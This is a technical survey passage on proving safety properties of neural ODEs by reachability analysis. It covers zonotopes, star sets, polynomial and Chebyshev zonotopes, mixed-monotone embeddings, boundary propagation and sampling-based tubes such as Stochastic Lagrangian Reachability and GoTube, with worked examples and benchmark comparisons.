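Over the parallelogram, x1 − x2 has centre value 2, and the generators can shift it by at most |1| and |0|. It therefore lies between 1 and 3, and the first class always has the higher score. Over the box, x1 − x2 can be as low as −1, so the check is inconclusive.

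A star set generalises this representation by keeping the centre and basis vectors but allowing any linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α, not only −1 ≤ αi ≤ 1. Such constraints arise when a ReLU layer comes before the ODE block, because each kink cuts the set along a flat boundary. Suppose a cut in the example has imposed α1 + α2 ≥ −1, which removes one corner of the initial box. The flow changes the centre and the basis vectors but not the constraint. Since x1(1) = 2 + α1 + α2, the star set gives a lower bound of 1 on x1(1), while the parallelogram gives 0. No zonotope can represent the cut set exactly, because it is no longer centrally symmetric. However, computing each bound now requires solving a small linear program.

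NNVODE, a tool by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, uses star sets for linear ODE blocks and for the ordinary layers around them. They describe the star-set method as more scalable than zonotope methods for these blocks. However, a linear block can only apply a linear map, so the rest of the model must supply any nonlinearity. The formula also gives the reachable set only at chosen instants. To cover the tube between them, tools take the convex hull of two consecutive sets and enlarge it to allow for curved paths, which reintroduces a time step and a small error.

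### Conservative linearization

The usual way to handle a nonlinear vector field f is to replace it with a linear function for one short time step and account for the difference. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss developed this approach for zonotopes in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. CORA, a widely used MATLAB toolbox, builds on their method. Sayed and colleagues explain that a user can apply CORA to a neural ODE by treating the network like any other nonlinear vector field.

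One step of length 0.1 for the running example, x' = −tanh(x) with x(0) in [0.4, 0.6], goes as follows:

1. **Choose a point.** The initial set has centre 0.5. Moving it half a step along the flow gives x* = 0.477, which is nearer the middle of the region that the trajectories cross.
2. **Linearise.** The tangent to f at x* is −0.444 − 0.803 (x − 0.477).
3. **Propagate.** The exponential e^(−0.803 × 0.1) is 0.923, so the generator 0.1 shrinks to 0.0923. The centre moves to 0.4556.
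4. **Bound the difference.** By Taylor's theorem, f differs from its tangent by ½ f''(ξ)(x − x*)², for some ξ between x and x*. The Picard test of the previous section showed that trajectories stay in [0.346, 0.6] during the step, so x is at most 0.131 from x*. On that interval f'' is at most 0.765. The difference is therefore at most 0.0066.
5. **Add it back.** The method treats the difference as an unknown input that can take any value in [−0.0066, 0.0066] throughout the step. Over 0.1 units of time, this input can shift the state by at most 0.0006, which becomes a new generator.

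The result is 0.4556 ± 0.0923 ± 0.0006, which gives the interval [0.3627, 0.5485]. The exact interval is [0.3636, 0.5482]. After ten such steps, the enclosure is [0.148, 0.233], which again proves x(1) > 0.1 without splitting.

With n states, the bound in step 4 applies to each component of f separately. For component i it is

Lᵢ = ½ γᵀ |Jᵢ| γ,

where γ lists how far the set reaches from x* along each axis and |Jᵢ| holds the largest absolute values of the second derivatives of fᵢ over the set. This part of the calculation uses only the box around the zonotope, so it ignores the zonotope's orientation.

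The region in the example came from the Picard test. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) describes a loop that applies the same guess-and-check method to the error set. The first guess is an enlarged copy of the previous step's error set. The loop took one to three rounds on the paper's benchmarks.

### Reducing the number of generators

Each step adds up to n generators, one for each component of the error. A ten-state model analysed over 100 steps could end with 1,010 generators, and every later step would multiply all of them by a matrix. Tools therefore cap the order of the zonotope, which is the number of generators divided by the number of states. Kochdumper and Althoff suggest a cap of 50. Once a zonotope exceeds the cap, the tool encloses it in one with fewer generators, which reintroduces wrapping.

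Take the parallelogram from the linear example, with generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), and add an error generator (0, 0.1). The exact shape is a hexagon with area 4.8. Suppose the cap allows only two generators. There are two common ways to get there:

- **Boxing** replaces generators with the tightest box around them. Here it gives the generators (2, 0) and (0, 1.1), and an area of 8.8.
- **Absorption** writes the surplus generator in terms of the ones it keeps and stretches those to cover it. Here (0, 0.1) is 0.1 × (1, 1) − 0.1 × (1, 0), so both kept generators grow by 10%. The area becomes 4.84.

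A limit of two generators is extreme. With a higher limit, tools enclose only the excess generators in a box, typically the shortest ones, and overestimate the set less. Absorbing errors into the kept generators is not always better than boxing them. If the kept generators are nearly parallel, small errors need large coefficients, which enlarge the set.

In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) choose between boxing and absorption separately for each generator. They estimate the over-approximation each option would add using the linear map that the next step will apply, since a box that adds little error now may add much more once it is rotated. They tested the method in CORA on eleven nonlinear benchmark scenarios against four established reduction methods. It gave substantially tighter final sets on almost all of them, even compared with the best of the four for each case, and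 took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two benchmarks, which they attribute to poor predictions of the next map. Some analyses that used a single established method failed because the sets exploded, so the choice of reduction method can decide whether a proof succeeds.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Linear dynamics keep a convex set convex, but nonlinear dynamics generally don't. Earlier, the flow x' = 0, y' = x² bent a segment into an arc that no convex shape can enclose tightly. A polynomial zonotope lets the coefficients multiply each other:

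{ c + Σ (α1^e1 · α2^e2 · … ) gi + Σ βj qj }.

Every α and β lies between −1 and 1, and each generator gi has its own list of whole-number exponents. The gi are dependent generators, because several of them can share the same α. The qj are independent generators, each with its own β, as in an ordinary zonotope. The arc is the set of points (α, α²), with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) that share one α. A polynomial zonotope can represent the set of any Taylor model exactly, with the polynomial in the dependent part and the interval remainder in the independent part.

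Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the benefit of sharing coefficients between terms with x' = −x + x², starting from x(0) = α in [−1, 1]. For a step of length 1, the linear part contributes 0.368 α and the quadratic part, held at its initial value, contributes 0.632 α². An ordinary zonotope must replace α² with 0.5 + 0.5 α₂, where α₂ is a new, independent coefficient, and this gives the interval [−0.368, 1]. A polynomial zonotope keeps α² and gives [−0.054, 1], the exact range of 0.368 α + 0.632 α². Neither interval is yet a proven enclosure because the quadratic term changes during the step, so the method must add an error set to both. The exact reachable set is [−0.225, 1].

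The proposed form is sparse, meaning it stores only the products that occur. For one polynomial of degree 10 in 20 coefficients, it needs one generator, while an earlier form needed about 30 million. Order reduction still applies, but it encloses the smallest terms in an ordinary zonotope, which removes their dependence on the α's. Error terms are also added as independent generators. When independent generators account for too much of the set's volume, the algorithm converts them into dependent ones with new α's, but this requires another enclosure.

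The extra precision can save time as well as space. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state system that settles into a repeating cycle, ordinary zonotopes took 9 seconds and sparse polynomial zonotopes took 17, but only the polynomial ones could prove the cycle stable without splitting the set. On a drivetrain model with 11 states, all the representations could prove the property with splitting. Ordinary zonotopes needed 221 seconds to do so, while sparse polynomial zonotopes needed 15 seconds without it. Both systems have short explicit equations, unlike a neural vector field.

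### Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes

CORA's polynomial step still uses a Taylor expansion at one point. Xie and Alanwar also represent sets as polynomial zonotopes but use a different polynomial approximation. Their method follows a system in discrete steps. Each step may be a fourth-order Runge–Kutta update (a standard solver formula that evaluates f four times). The method breaks the update into sums, products and one-variable functions such as tanh. Polynomial zonotopes handle sums and products exactly, so only the one-variable functions need approximating.

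Suppose the input to a tanh lies in the interval [m − w, m + w]. The method takes the polynomial of degree N that agrees with tanh at N + 1 Chebyshev points, which spread over the whole interval and crowd towards its ends. It then needs a number r that bounds the error everywhere on the interval. It computes several such bounds and keeps the smallest:

- One uses the largest size M of the function on an ellipse around the interval in the complex plane, and equals 4M / ((ρ − 1) ρ^N). Here ρ measures the size of the ellipse, which must not contain a point where the function is infinite.
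- Another uses the derivative of order N + 1. It is 2^N times smaller than the corresponding bound for a Taylor polynomial of the same degree.
- A crude one simply adds the largest size of the function to the sum of the polynomial's coefficients in absolute value. It stops r from growing without limit on wide intervals.

On the interval [0.4, 0.6] with N = 1, the derivative bound for tanh is 0.0019, compared with 0.0038 for the tangent at 0.5. The gap grows quickly as the interval widens and the degree increases. For a sigmoid on [−4, 4], the degree-8 error is 0.0018 for Chebyshev and 2.1 for Taylor, which is more than the sigmoid's whole range. The method then adds r to the zonotope as an independent error.

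The gains are much smaller over a full analysis. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest initial set that each method could propagate to the end, with N = 4 and everything but the polynomial held fixed. The Chebyshev method handled sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor method did on a pendulum, an oscillator with rational damping and a system with a sigmoid switch. On an oscillator benchmark with a neural controller, the factor was 1.34 for a sigmoid network and 1.67 for a tanh network. In two test cases, this turned an UNKNOWN verdict into a proof. At the initial sets published by the benchmark community, however, the Taylor and Chebyshev results agreed to eight digits. For a classifier of handwritten digits under changes of brightness and contrast, the Chebyshev method certified on average 1.12 times as much change.

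The advantage on the simpler systems was 1.33 to 1.38 in early runs and fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after the researchers strengthened the comparison by giving the Taylor method better error bounds. They attribute the remaining limit on the advantage to wrapping, because their implementation stores its remainders in an axis-aligned box. A rotating frame like Lohner's might therefore increase the advantage. None of the test systems was a neural ODE, but the method should suit one with a tanh vector field once it includes the error bound that the continuous flow requires.

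### Where the enclosures break down

The linearization error grows with the square of the set's size. As a rough model, suppose that trajectories converge at rate a and that every second derivative is at most k. With one state and very short steps, the radius r of the computed set follows

r' = −a r + (k/2) r².

If r starts below 2a/k, the set shrinks. Above that threshold, the method's added error outweighs the real convergence and the enclosure grows to infinity in finite time, as the solution of x' = x² does. For the running example, the threshold is about 2, far above the actual radius of 0.1.

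Adding states lowers the threshold because the bound γᵀ|Jᵢ|γ sums n² products. If all second derivatives are of similar size, the threshold falls to 2a/(k n²). With ten states and the same a and k, it is about 0.02, so a set of radius 0.1 would blow up. Sparse systems avoid this worst case. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss analysed a chain of water tanks in which each tank interacts with few others, and computation time rose from 18 seconds for six tanks to 704 seconds for thirty. A fully connected neural vector field usually has no such sparsity. With 50 states, it has 125,000 second derivatives to bound at each step, or about half that if the tool exploits symmetry.

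Shortening the time step cannot remove the part of the linearization error bound that comes from the width of the initial set. In the first step of the running example, that part is 0.0038, so shorter steps lower the bound from 0.0066 towards 0.0038. Lowering it further requires a higher-order expansion or a smaller set.

Splitting a zonotope halves one generator and produces two copies, with the centre moved by half the original generator in each direction. The other generators can make the copies overlap, and the overlap grows with the number of generators. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss therefore recommend reducing the order before a split, although this enlarges the set. Their algorithm tries each generator and splits the one that lowers the error most. One split reduces only the error terms that involve the halved generator, so cutting the whole bound to a quarter can take a split in every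 direction, which produces 2ⁿ pieces in n dimensions. Althoff gives this exponential growth as the reason for moving from linear to polynomial approximations in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets*.

The user also has to choose the step size and the cap on the order, which affect each other. Longer steps increase the linearization error, while shorter steps produce more generators and so require more reductions, each of which adds wrapping error. Kochdumper and Althoff found that the step size had the largest effect on their results. For linear systems, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) presents an algorithm that takes an error limit, reserves part of it for order reduction and picks the time steps to fit the rest. Nonlinear systems are harder to tune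 this way because the linearization error in each step depends on how much the set has already grown. NNVODE offers its zonotope and polynomial-zonotope methods both with fixed settings and in adaptive versions that adjust the settings during the analysis.

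## Mixed-monotone embeddings and boundary propagation

Two trajectories were enough to solve the running example, but that shortcut works only in one dimension. Two methods extend part of it to systems with several states. Mixed monotonicity computes a lower and an upper corner that bound every trajectory, and boundary analysis propagates only the boundary of the initial set.

### When two corners are enough

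For two states x and y, write x ≤ y if every component of x is at most the matching component of y. A system ẋ = f(x) is monotone if trajectories that start in this order stay in it. According to Coogan's *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, this holds exactly when every off-diagonal entry ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ of the Jacobian is nonnegative, meaning that raising one component of the state never reduces the rate of change of another.

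The system x1' = −x1 + tanh(x2), x2' = −x2 + tanh(x1) passes this test. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of an initial box end at the lowest and highest corners of a new box that contains the reachable set. This is the smallest such box, because both corners are reachable.

Trained weights have both signs, so learned vector fields rarely pass the test. Mixed monotonicity handles them by separating the increasing influences from the decreasing ones. It needs a decomposition function g(x, y), which takes two states and meets three conditions:

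- g(x, x) = f(x).
- Raising xⱼ never lowers gᵢ, for any j other than i.
- Raising any yⱼ never raises gᵢ.

The embedding system then has two copies of the state, l and u, which start at the lower and upper corners of the initial box:

l' = g(l, u), u' = g(u, l).

One solution of this system, which has 2n states, gives a box [l(t), u(t)] that contains the reachable set at every time t.

To see why, follow a trajectory x(t) until it touches a face of the box, say the lower face of axis i. At that moment xᵢ = lᵢ, and the other components lie between l and u. Therefore

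lᵢ' = gᵢ(l, u) ≤ gᵢ(x, u) ≤ gᵢ(x, x) = fᵢ(x) = xᵢ'.

Going from l to x raises only components other than i, which gives the first inequality. Going from u to x lowers the second argument, which gives the second inequality. The face rises no faster than the trajectory, so the trajectory cannot cross it. If the speeds are equal, we can lower the face's speed by a tiny amount, repeat the argument, and let the amount go to zero. The same argument applies to the upper faces. Coogan proves the result by showing that the embedding system is monotone after a change of sign in u.

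The argument does not depend on how xᵢ affects its own rate of change, so the diagonal of the Jacobian needs no bound. The method therefore accounts fully for any damping that a state applies to itself, which a Lipschitz constant does not capture. In the running example, the Jacobian has no off-diagonal entries, so the decomposition function is g(x, y) = −tanh(x) and the embedding system consists of the trajectories from 0.4 and 0.6. These trajectories give the exact reachable set, [0.151, 0.232].

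### Building the decomposition function

Coogan notes that every system with a Lipschitz vector field has a decomposition function, so every neural ODE with such a vector field is mixed monotone. The tightest decomposition function takes the minimum of fᵢ over the lower face of the box along axis i and the maximum over the upper face. These extrema rarely have a closed form, and when they do, the number of cases in the formula generally grows exponentially with the number of states.

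Practical tools start from bounds on the Jacobian instead. They compute a rough reachable tube, then use interval arithmetic to find a range [a, b] for each off-diagonal entry ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ over the tube. The range determines how gᵢ uses xⱼ and yⱼ:

- If a ≥ 0, the influence is always increasing, and gᵢ evaluates fᵢ at xⱼ.
- If b ≤ 0, the influence is always decreasing, and gᵢ evaluates fᵢ at yⱼ.
- If the range includes both signs and |a| is the smaller end, gᵢ evaluates fᵢ at xⱼ and adds |a|(xⱼ − yⱼ). The slope in xⱼ is now at least a + |a| = 0, and the slope in yⱼ is −|a|.
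- If b is the smaller end, gᵢ evaluates fᵢ at yⱼ and adds b(xⱼ − yⱼ).

The added terms vanish when x = y, so g(x, x) = f(x) still holds. But in the embedding system, each term pushes the lower face of the box down and the upper face up, at a speed proportional to the width of the box.

One of Coogan's examples shows how much the width of the computed interval depends on the tube used to bound the Jacobian. The system is x1' = x2² + 2, x2' = x1, with both states starting in [−0.5, 0.5]. The slope of x2² is 2x2, which changes sign. On the initial box, the true range of x1' is 2 to 2.25. Up to t = 0.25, x2 stays within [−0.6, 0.8], and the Jacobian bounds from this tube give a range of 1.05 to 3.45 on the same box. The wider tube [−5, 5] gives −7.75 to 12.25. At t = 0.25, the computed interval for x1 is 1.1 wide with the tightest decomposition function, 1.7 with the narrow tube and 7.8 with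 the wide one.

The TNODEV toolbox of Sayed and colleagues first computes the tube with CORA, so the method depends on a zonotope tool, although a rough tube is enough. The method then needs only one ordinary solver run, but a strict proof must also bound the solver's error. Each component gᵢ may require evaluating the network at a different mixture of l and u, so one evaluation of g can take n passes through the network. Evaluating f at x for every component takes one pass but usually adds larger correction terms.

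A network verifier can replace the Jacobian bounds. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) use an existing verifier to bound a controller's output over a box, and combine these bounds with a decomposition function for the physical system. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) instead proposes an architecture that is mixed monotone by construction, so no tool has to find a decomposition function afterwards.

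The embedding can also prove properties over unlimited time. If the lower corner of a box initially increases in every component and the upper corner initially decreases in every component, no trajectory ever leaves the box. For a two-state system with cubic damping and a disturbance bounded between −2 and 2, Coogan uses a single equilibrium of the embedding system to prove that every trajectory approaches the box [−1.37, 1.37] × [−1.95, 1.95] and that none leaves it after entering.

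### The rotating square again

The rotation x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 separates the weakness of the box from the weakness of the Jacobian bounds. Its Jacobian is constant, so the method needs no tube and no correction terms. The decomposition function is g(x, y) = (x2, −y1), which is also the tightest one. The embedding system is

l1' = l2, l2' = −u1, u1' = u2, u2' = −l1.

Subtracting the lower corner from the upper gives the widths w1 and w2 of the box:

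w1' = w2, w2' = w1.

The embedding's square therefore grows by a factor of e^t, while the true set only rotates. After one revolution the factor is e^(2π), or about 535, so a square of side 0.1 becomes a box of side 53.5. Repeated boxing in the first section approached the same limit as its steps shrank to zero, because the embedding in effect re-boxes the set at every instant.

Damping can offset this growth. Adding −c·x1 to the first equation and −c·x2 to the second makes the true set shrink at rate c, while the box changes at rate 1 − c. Both shrink with c = 2, but with c = 0.5 the true set shrinks while the box grows by a factor of 1.65 per unit of time. For linear systems, the box shrinks if each state's own damping exceeds the combined size of the influences from all the other states. immrax, the interval tool that returned infinite volumes in most of Shen and Chou's quadrotor runs,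 uses embeddings of this kind.

Sampled-data mixed monotonicity avoids the repeated boxing by decomposing the flow map instead of the vector field. It needs bounds on the sensitivity matrix, which holds the derivatives of the final state with respect to the initial state. For the rotation, this matrix is known exactly, and after 45 degrees it gives the tightest box, of side 0.141. After a full turn the matrix is the identity, so the box's side is 0.1 again.

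For a neural ODE, the sensitivity matrix varies between trajectories and obeys its own differential equation. Bounds on the matrix also widen over time, so the wrapping may reappear in those bounds. Coogan adds that for a system with discrete steps, even the tightest decomposition gives the tightest box for only one step, and feeding each box into the next step generally loses that tightness.

### Following only the boundary

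A flow map is a homeomorphism (a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse), so it sends the boundary of the initial set to the boundary of its image. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to verify neural ODEs and other invertible networks by propagating only the boundary of the initial set. If the boundary's image lies in the safe set, so does the image of the whole initial set.

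The proof is short when the safe set is convex. Suppose every boundary state ends in the safe set, but some interior state ends at a point p outside it. By convexity, some ray from p misses the safe set entirely. The reachable set is bounded, so the ray must leave it. The exit point is on the boundary of the reachable set, so it is the image of a boundary state. But it is also on the ray, so it is outside the safe set, which is a contradiction.

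The safe set must have no cavities, but it need not be convex. Liang and colleagues require it to be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. In three or more dimensions that condition is too weak, because a hollow shell satisfies it. For example, if the initial set is a solid unit ball, the flow leaves every point fixed, and the safe set is the shell between radius 0.9 and 1.1, then the ball's whole boundary is safe but its centre is not. Most specifications use boxes, zonotopes or convex polytopes, which have no cavities.

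Verifying that a system avoids an obstacle raises the same problem, since the reachable set could surround the obstacle. The tool can check the boundary over the whole time span, because an obstacle that starts outside the set can get inside only if the moving boundary passes over it.

A box with n states has 2n faces, so without splitting, boundary analysis replaces one reachability computation with 2n smaller ones. The saving comes when the set has to be split. Cutting each axis into m parts gives mⁿ pieces of the full box, but 2n·mⁿ⁻¹ pieces of its faces. On a small network with two inputs, Liang and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove the same property both ways, which took 10,000 pieces with the full set and 400 with its boundary.

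Their test on a neural ODE used a nonlinear spiral with two states, an initial box of side 1 and a time horizon of 6. CORA computed the enclosures. With the boundary of the box split into 16 pieces, the method proved safety in 221 seconds. Splitting the full box into 16 pieces gave no verdict, and a proof took 49 pieces and 671 seconds. Each piece took just under 14 seconds in both proofs, so the boundary method was faster only because it needed fewer pieces.

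By this count, boundary analysis needs fewer pieces only if m exceeds 2n. With ten states and five parts per axis, the full box has about 9.8 million pieces and the faces have 39 million. The count somewhat understates the benefit of using faces, because each face is flat in one direction and its enclosure therefore tends to be tighter. Still, boundary analysis leaves the exponential growth in n almost unchanged.

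Boundary propagation also does not remove wrapping. If we apply the embedding to each edge of the rotating square and enclose the four results in one box, the box's side after one turn is 26.9 instead of 53.5. The box is about half as wide, but it still grows exponentially.

### Layers that are not invertible

The argument covers the ODE block, but a general neural ODE also has ordinary layers, many of which, including ReLU layers, are not one-to-one. A digit classifier, for example, maps 784 pixels to 10 scores, so it cannot be a homeomorphism.

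Layers that add dimensions cause a different problem. The augmented neural ODEs of the first section append zeros to the input, which makes a solid initial set flat in the larger space. The flat set has no interior there, so its boundary is the whole set and propagating only the boundary saves no computation.

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren et al., 2023) handles layers that reduce the dimension by replacing homeomorphisms with open maps, which send open sets to open sets. An open map may send some boundary points of the input set to the interior of the image, but every boundary point of the image still comes from a boundary point of the input set, which is all the safety proof needs. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before, every weight matrix has full rank, and every activation function is continuous and strictly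 increasing. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU satisfy the activation condition, but plain ReLU does not.

The gain from boundary propagation can be small. One of their examples is a network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Because the first step widens the network from two to four neurons, they propagated the full input set through that step, enclosed the result in a box, and propagated only the box's eight faces through the remaining layers. The two output ranges were 5% and 10% narrower than with plain interval propagation.

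If a map folds only part of the input set, a tool can discard the regions where the map is locally invertible, as long as they don't touch the boundary. On a network with two inputs, Liang and colleagues divided the input set into 40,000 cells and used interval arithmetic to find cells where the determinant of the Jacobian is never zero. This let them drop all but 9,071 cells. An exact flow is always invertible and doesn't need this check, but a numerical solver's steps may not be invertible. For the running example, an Euler step gives x − h·tanh(x), which folds the line near zero if h is greater than 1.

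When more layers follow the ODE block, the tool must also enclose the images of the faces in a solid shape before it continues, which adds some over-approximation.

### Measured against zonotopes and star sets

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, compared mixed-monotone embeddings and boundary propagation with CORA's zonotopes and with NNV 2.0, a verifier that now includes the star-set methods of NNVODE. They ran the embeddings in TIRA, a toolbox for interval reachability. The test systems were a two-state spiral over one unit of time and a five-state fixed-point attractor, x' = −10⁻⁶x + W tanh(x), over two units.

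They ran the embedding in three ways. The single-step variant integrates it once over the whole time span. The incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the current box. The boundary variant runs it on each face of the initial box. The tightness scores below are for projections of the enclosure onto pairs of states, and lower scores mean tighter enclosures.

| Method | Spiral, tightness | Attractor, tightness (x1–x2, x3–x4, x4–x5) | Spiral, seconds | Attractor, seconds |
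|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.61 | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 | 19.64 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary | 1.15 | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 | 70.83 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 | 17.25 | 11.98 |
| Embedding, single-step | 24.59 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Embedding, incremental | 24.59 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 63.13 | 25.41 |
| Embedding, boundary | 12.05 | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 | 2.84 | 7.06 |
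| Sampled-data, single-step | 12.14 | 33.57, 40.67, 8.05 | 0.95 | 1.34 |

The single-step embedding was 30 times faster than CORA on the spiral and 16 times faster on the attractor. Sayed and colleagues also cite a 131-fold speed-up on the attractor, but that is relative to CORA's much slower boundary run. On the spiral, the embedding's enclosure was far looser than CORA's, as one would expect from the rotation test. On the attractor, the embedding was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and gave a tighter enclosure in all three projections, although CORA's was tighter still.

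Restarting the embedding on the spiral took 96 times as long and gave the same result. This is expected if the Jacobian bounds stay the same, because restarting a differential equation from the point where it stopped continues the same solution. An incremental run can help only if it computes a new, narrower tube for each time interval. Restarting does change the result of the sampled-data method, which boxes the set at each stop, and on the spiral its score worsened from 12.14 to 23.24. The sampled-data method was also far looser than the ordinary embedding on the attractor, so avoiding repeated boxing did not reliably give tighter results.

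Boundary analysis halved the embedding's score on the spiral and made no difference on the attractor. With CORA, it gave the tightest enclosures in the study, but it took 3.6 times as long as CORA on the full set for the spiral, whose initial set has four faces, and 8.3 times as long for the attractor, whose initial set has ten. This is consistent with the time savings that Liang and colleagues reported, because verifying their property required splitting the set, and the boundary needed fewer pieces. Here CORA covered the full set in one run.

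Sayed and colleagues recommend the embedding for high-dimensional and real-time uses, but these two systems have only two and five states. In their later TNODEV paper, they measured the average width per axis instead and found that CORA's enclosures were 4.3 times narrower on the spiral and 1.4 times narrower on the attractor. TNODEV compensates by splitting the initial set and running the embedding on each piece, which is practical because each run is fast.

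## Sampling-based tubes with statistical guarantees

Simulating individual trajectories involves no over-approximation but covers only finitely many starting points. The methods in this section simulate many trajectories and use probability theory to bound where the others can go.

### Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability

Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*. The initial set is a ball with centre x0 and radius δ0. Write Φ for the flow map at a chosen time t. SLR follows the centre to Φ(x0) and looks for the trajectory that ends farthest from it:

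δ(t) = max d(x) over the initial ball, where d(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x0)‖.

A ball of radius δ(t) around Φ(x0) contains the reachable set at time t. The farthest point of a set lies on its boundary, and the flow maps boundary to boundary, so SLR searches only the surface of the initial ball.

At each time, SLR picks a matrix A and measures a displacement v by the length of A·v, so the norm can weight directions differently and the "ball" is an ellipsoid. It chooses A from the centre's trajectory to keep the ellipsoid's volume small. For a linear flow with matrix F, setting A = F⁻¹ makes the ellipsoid exactly equal to the image of the initial ball. For a nonlinear flow, the ellipsoid can stay larger than the reachable set however many points SLR samples, because an ellipsoid is convex and the reachable set may not be.

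Each ellipsoid comes from the initial ball and not from the previous ellipsoid, so errors don't build up from one time to the next. The search at a given time goes as follows:

1. Draw a point uniformly at random from the surface of the initial ball.
2. Move it along the surface by gradient descent on −d, which increases d, until it reaches a local maximum.
3. Work out a cap around every visited point, a patch of the surface where d cannot exceed the best value found so far by more than a tolerance factor μ.
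4. Repeat until the probability that some cap contains the true maximum reaches 1 − γ.

Step 2 needs the sensitivity matrix F (the derivative of the flow map), which obeys the variational equation

F' = (∂f/∂x) F, with F = I at the start,

where the Jacobian ∂f/∂x is evaluated along the trajectory. A solver can integrate F together with the state, which makes n + n² equations for n states. Gruenbacher and colleagues estimate that this halves the run time compared with the usual way of training neural ODEs, which needs a second pass backwards in time. In the running example F is a single number, and at t = 1 it ranges from 0.393 for the start 0.4 to 0.425 for the start 0.6.

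The caps in step 3 use a Lipschitz bound. Let m be the largest distance found so far, and let λ be an upper bound on the norm of F near the point x. Moving the starting point by r changes d by at most λr, so d stays below μm within a radius of

r(x) = (μm − d(x)) / λ.

The bound λ must hold over the whole cap, but the size of the cap depends on λ. SLR therefore starts with a bound for the whole ball, computes r, and repeats the calculation on the smaller region. It gets λ by solving the variational equation in interval arithmetic. Every cap grows when the search finds a larger m, so SLR uses gradient steps in the search.

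If the true maximiser lies in one of the caps, its distance is at most μm, so an ellipsoid of radius μm contains every trajectory at that time. The caps therefore only need to contain this one unknown point, not cover the whole surface. The cap around a random draw contains it with probability equal to the cap's share of the surface area. SLR multiplies the probabilities of missing the point over all draws and stops when the product falls below γ. This product is not an exact probability, because the cap radii depend on the draws. The sample bound below avoids the problem by fixing one radius from the first draw.

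In one dimension, the "surface" of [0.4, 0.6] is its two end points. At t = 1 the centre has moved from 0.5 to 0.1905, and the end points are 0.0400 and 0.0416 away from it. With μ = 1.1 the caps have a radius of about 0.01, so a cap around one end point does not contain the other. SLR therefore has to draw the farther end point, 0.6, itself. Five draws miss it with probability 1/32, which is below γ = 0.05. The resulting interval is 0.1905 ± 0.0457, or [0.145, 0.236], which proves x(1) > 0.1. The exact interval is [0.151, 0.232].

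### What the probability covers

The probability 1 − γ is over SLR's random draws. If a user ran SLR many times with fresh draws and γ = 0.05, at least 95% of the runs would return an ellipsoid that contains the entire reachable set at the given time.

The 95% is a probability over runs of SLR, not the share of trajectories that lie inside the ellipsoid or the chance that a particular trajectory stays inside. Any ellipsoid SLR returns either contains all trajectories or doesn't, and the user can't tell which. If it doesn't, the theorem puts no limit on how many trajectories escape.

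The guarantee also applies to only one time at a time. Gruenbacher and colleagues write that it extends to the whole tube, but it does so only at a lower confidence. With 100 time steps and a 5% chance of failure at each, the chances of failure add up to 5, so the union bound gives no guarantee. Setting γ = 0.0005 at each step restores 95% confidence for all 100 steps together, but needs about 2.5 times as many samples. States between the chosen times have no guarantee.

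### How many samples it takes

SLR's sample bound gives the number of draws that is always enough:

N = ln γ / ln(1 − p), with p = (1 / 2√π) · Γ(n/2) / Γ((n+1)/2) · (ρ/δ0)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here p is a lower bound on the cap's share of the surface, Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions), and ρ is the radius of the cap's rim. For γ = 0.05 and ρ equal to half the ball's radius, this gives about 18 samples in 2 dimensions, 12,000 in 10 and 17 million in 20. The distance r from the cap's centre to its edge is slightly larger than ρ. If r is half the ball's radius instead, the counts are about 18, 16,000 and 32 million.

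Even these figures are optimistic, because caps that large require a loose tolerance μ. The bound guarantees only a cap radius of (μ − 1)·d(x1)/λ, where x1 is the first point drawn. Every trajectory ends within λδ0 of the central one, so this radius is at most (μ − 1)δ0. Caps of half the ball's radius therefore need μ ≥ 1.5, which in ten dimensions can multiply the ellipsoid's volume by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With μ = 1.1, the guaranteed caps are at most a tenth of the ball's radius, and the bound rises to 93 samples in 2 dimensions and 23 billion in 10. Actual runs can stop much earlier, since caps are larger around points where d is small. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest starting with a large μ and lowering it only if the tube touches an unsafe region.

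Higher confidence adds little by comparison. Going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of samples by 2.3 in any dimension.

### GoTube

The 2020 paper on SLR proves its theorems but reports no experiments. In *GoTube*, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) report that when they implemented SLR, the run time blew up on small systems such as the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle, even after they had fixed problems with the sampling and with vanishing gradients. They attribute this to the interval arithmetic used to compute λ, the gradient descent, and simulating so many starting points. Interval arithmetic can also reintroduce wrapping, which loosens λ. A loose λ shrinks the caps, so the run takes longer, but it does not widen the tube.

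GoTube, their replacement, uses more random samples instead of gradient descent and simulates them in large batches on a graphics processor. It also continues its simulated trajectories from one time step to the next. Each step after the first takes roughly the same time, so the run time grows linearly with the horizon.

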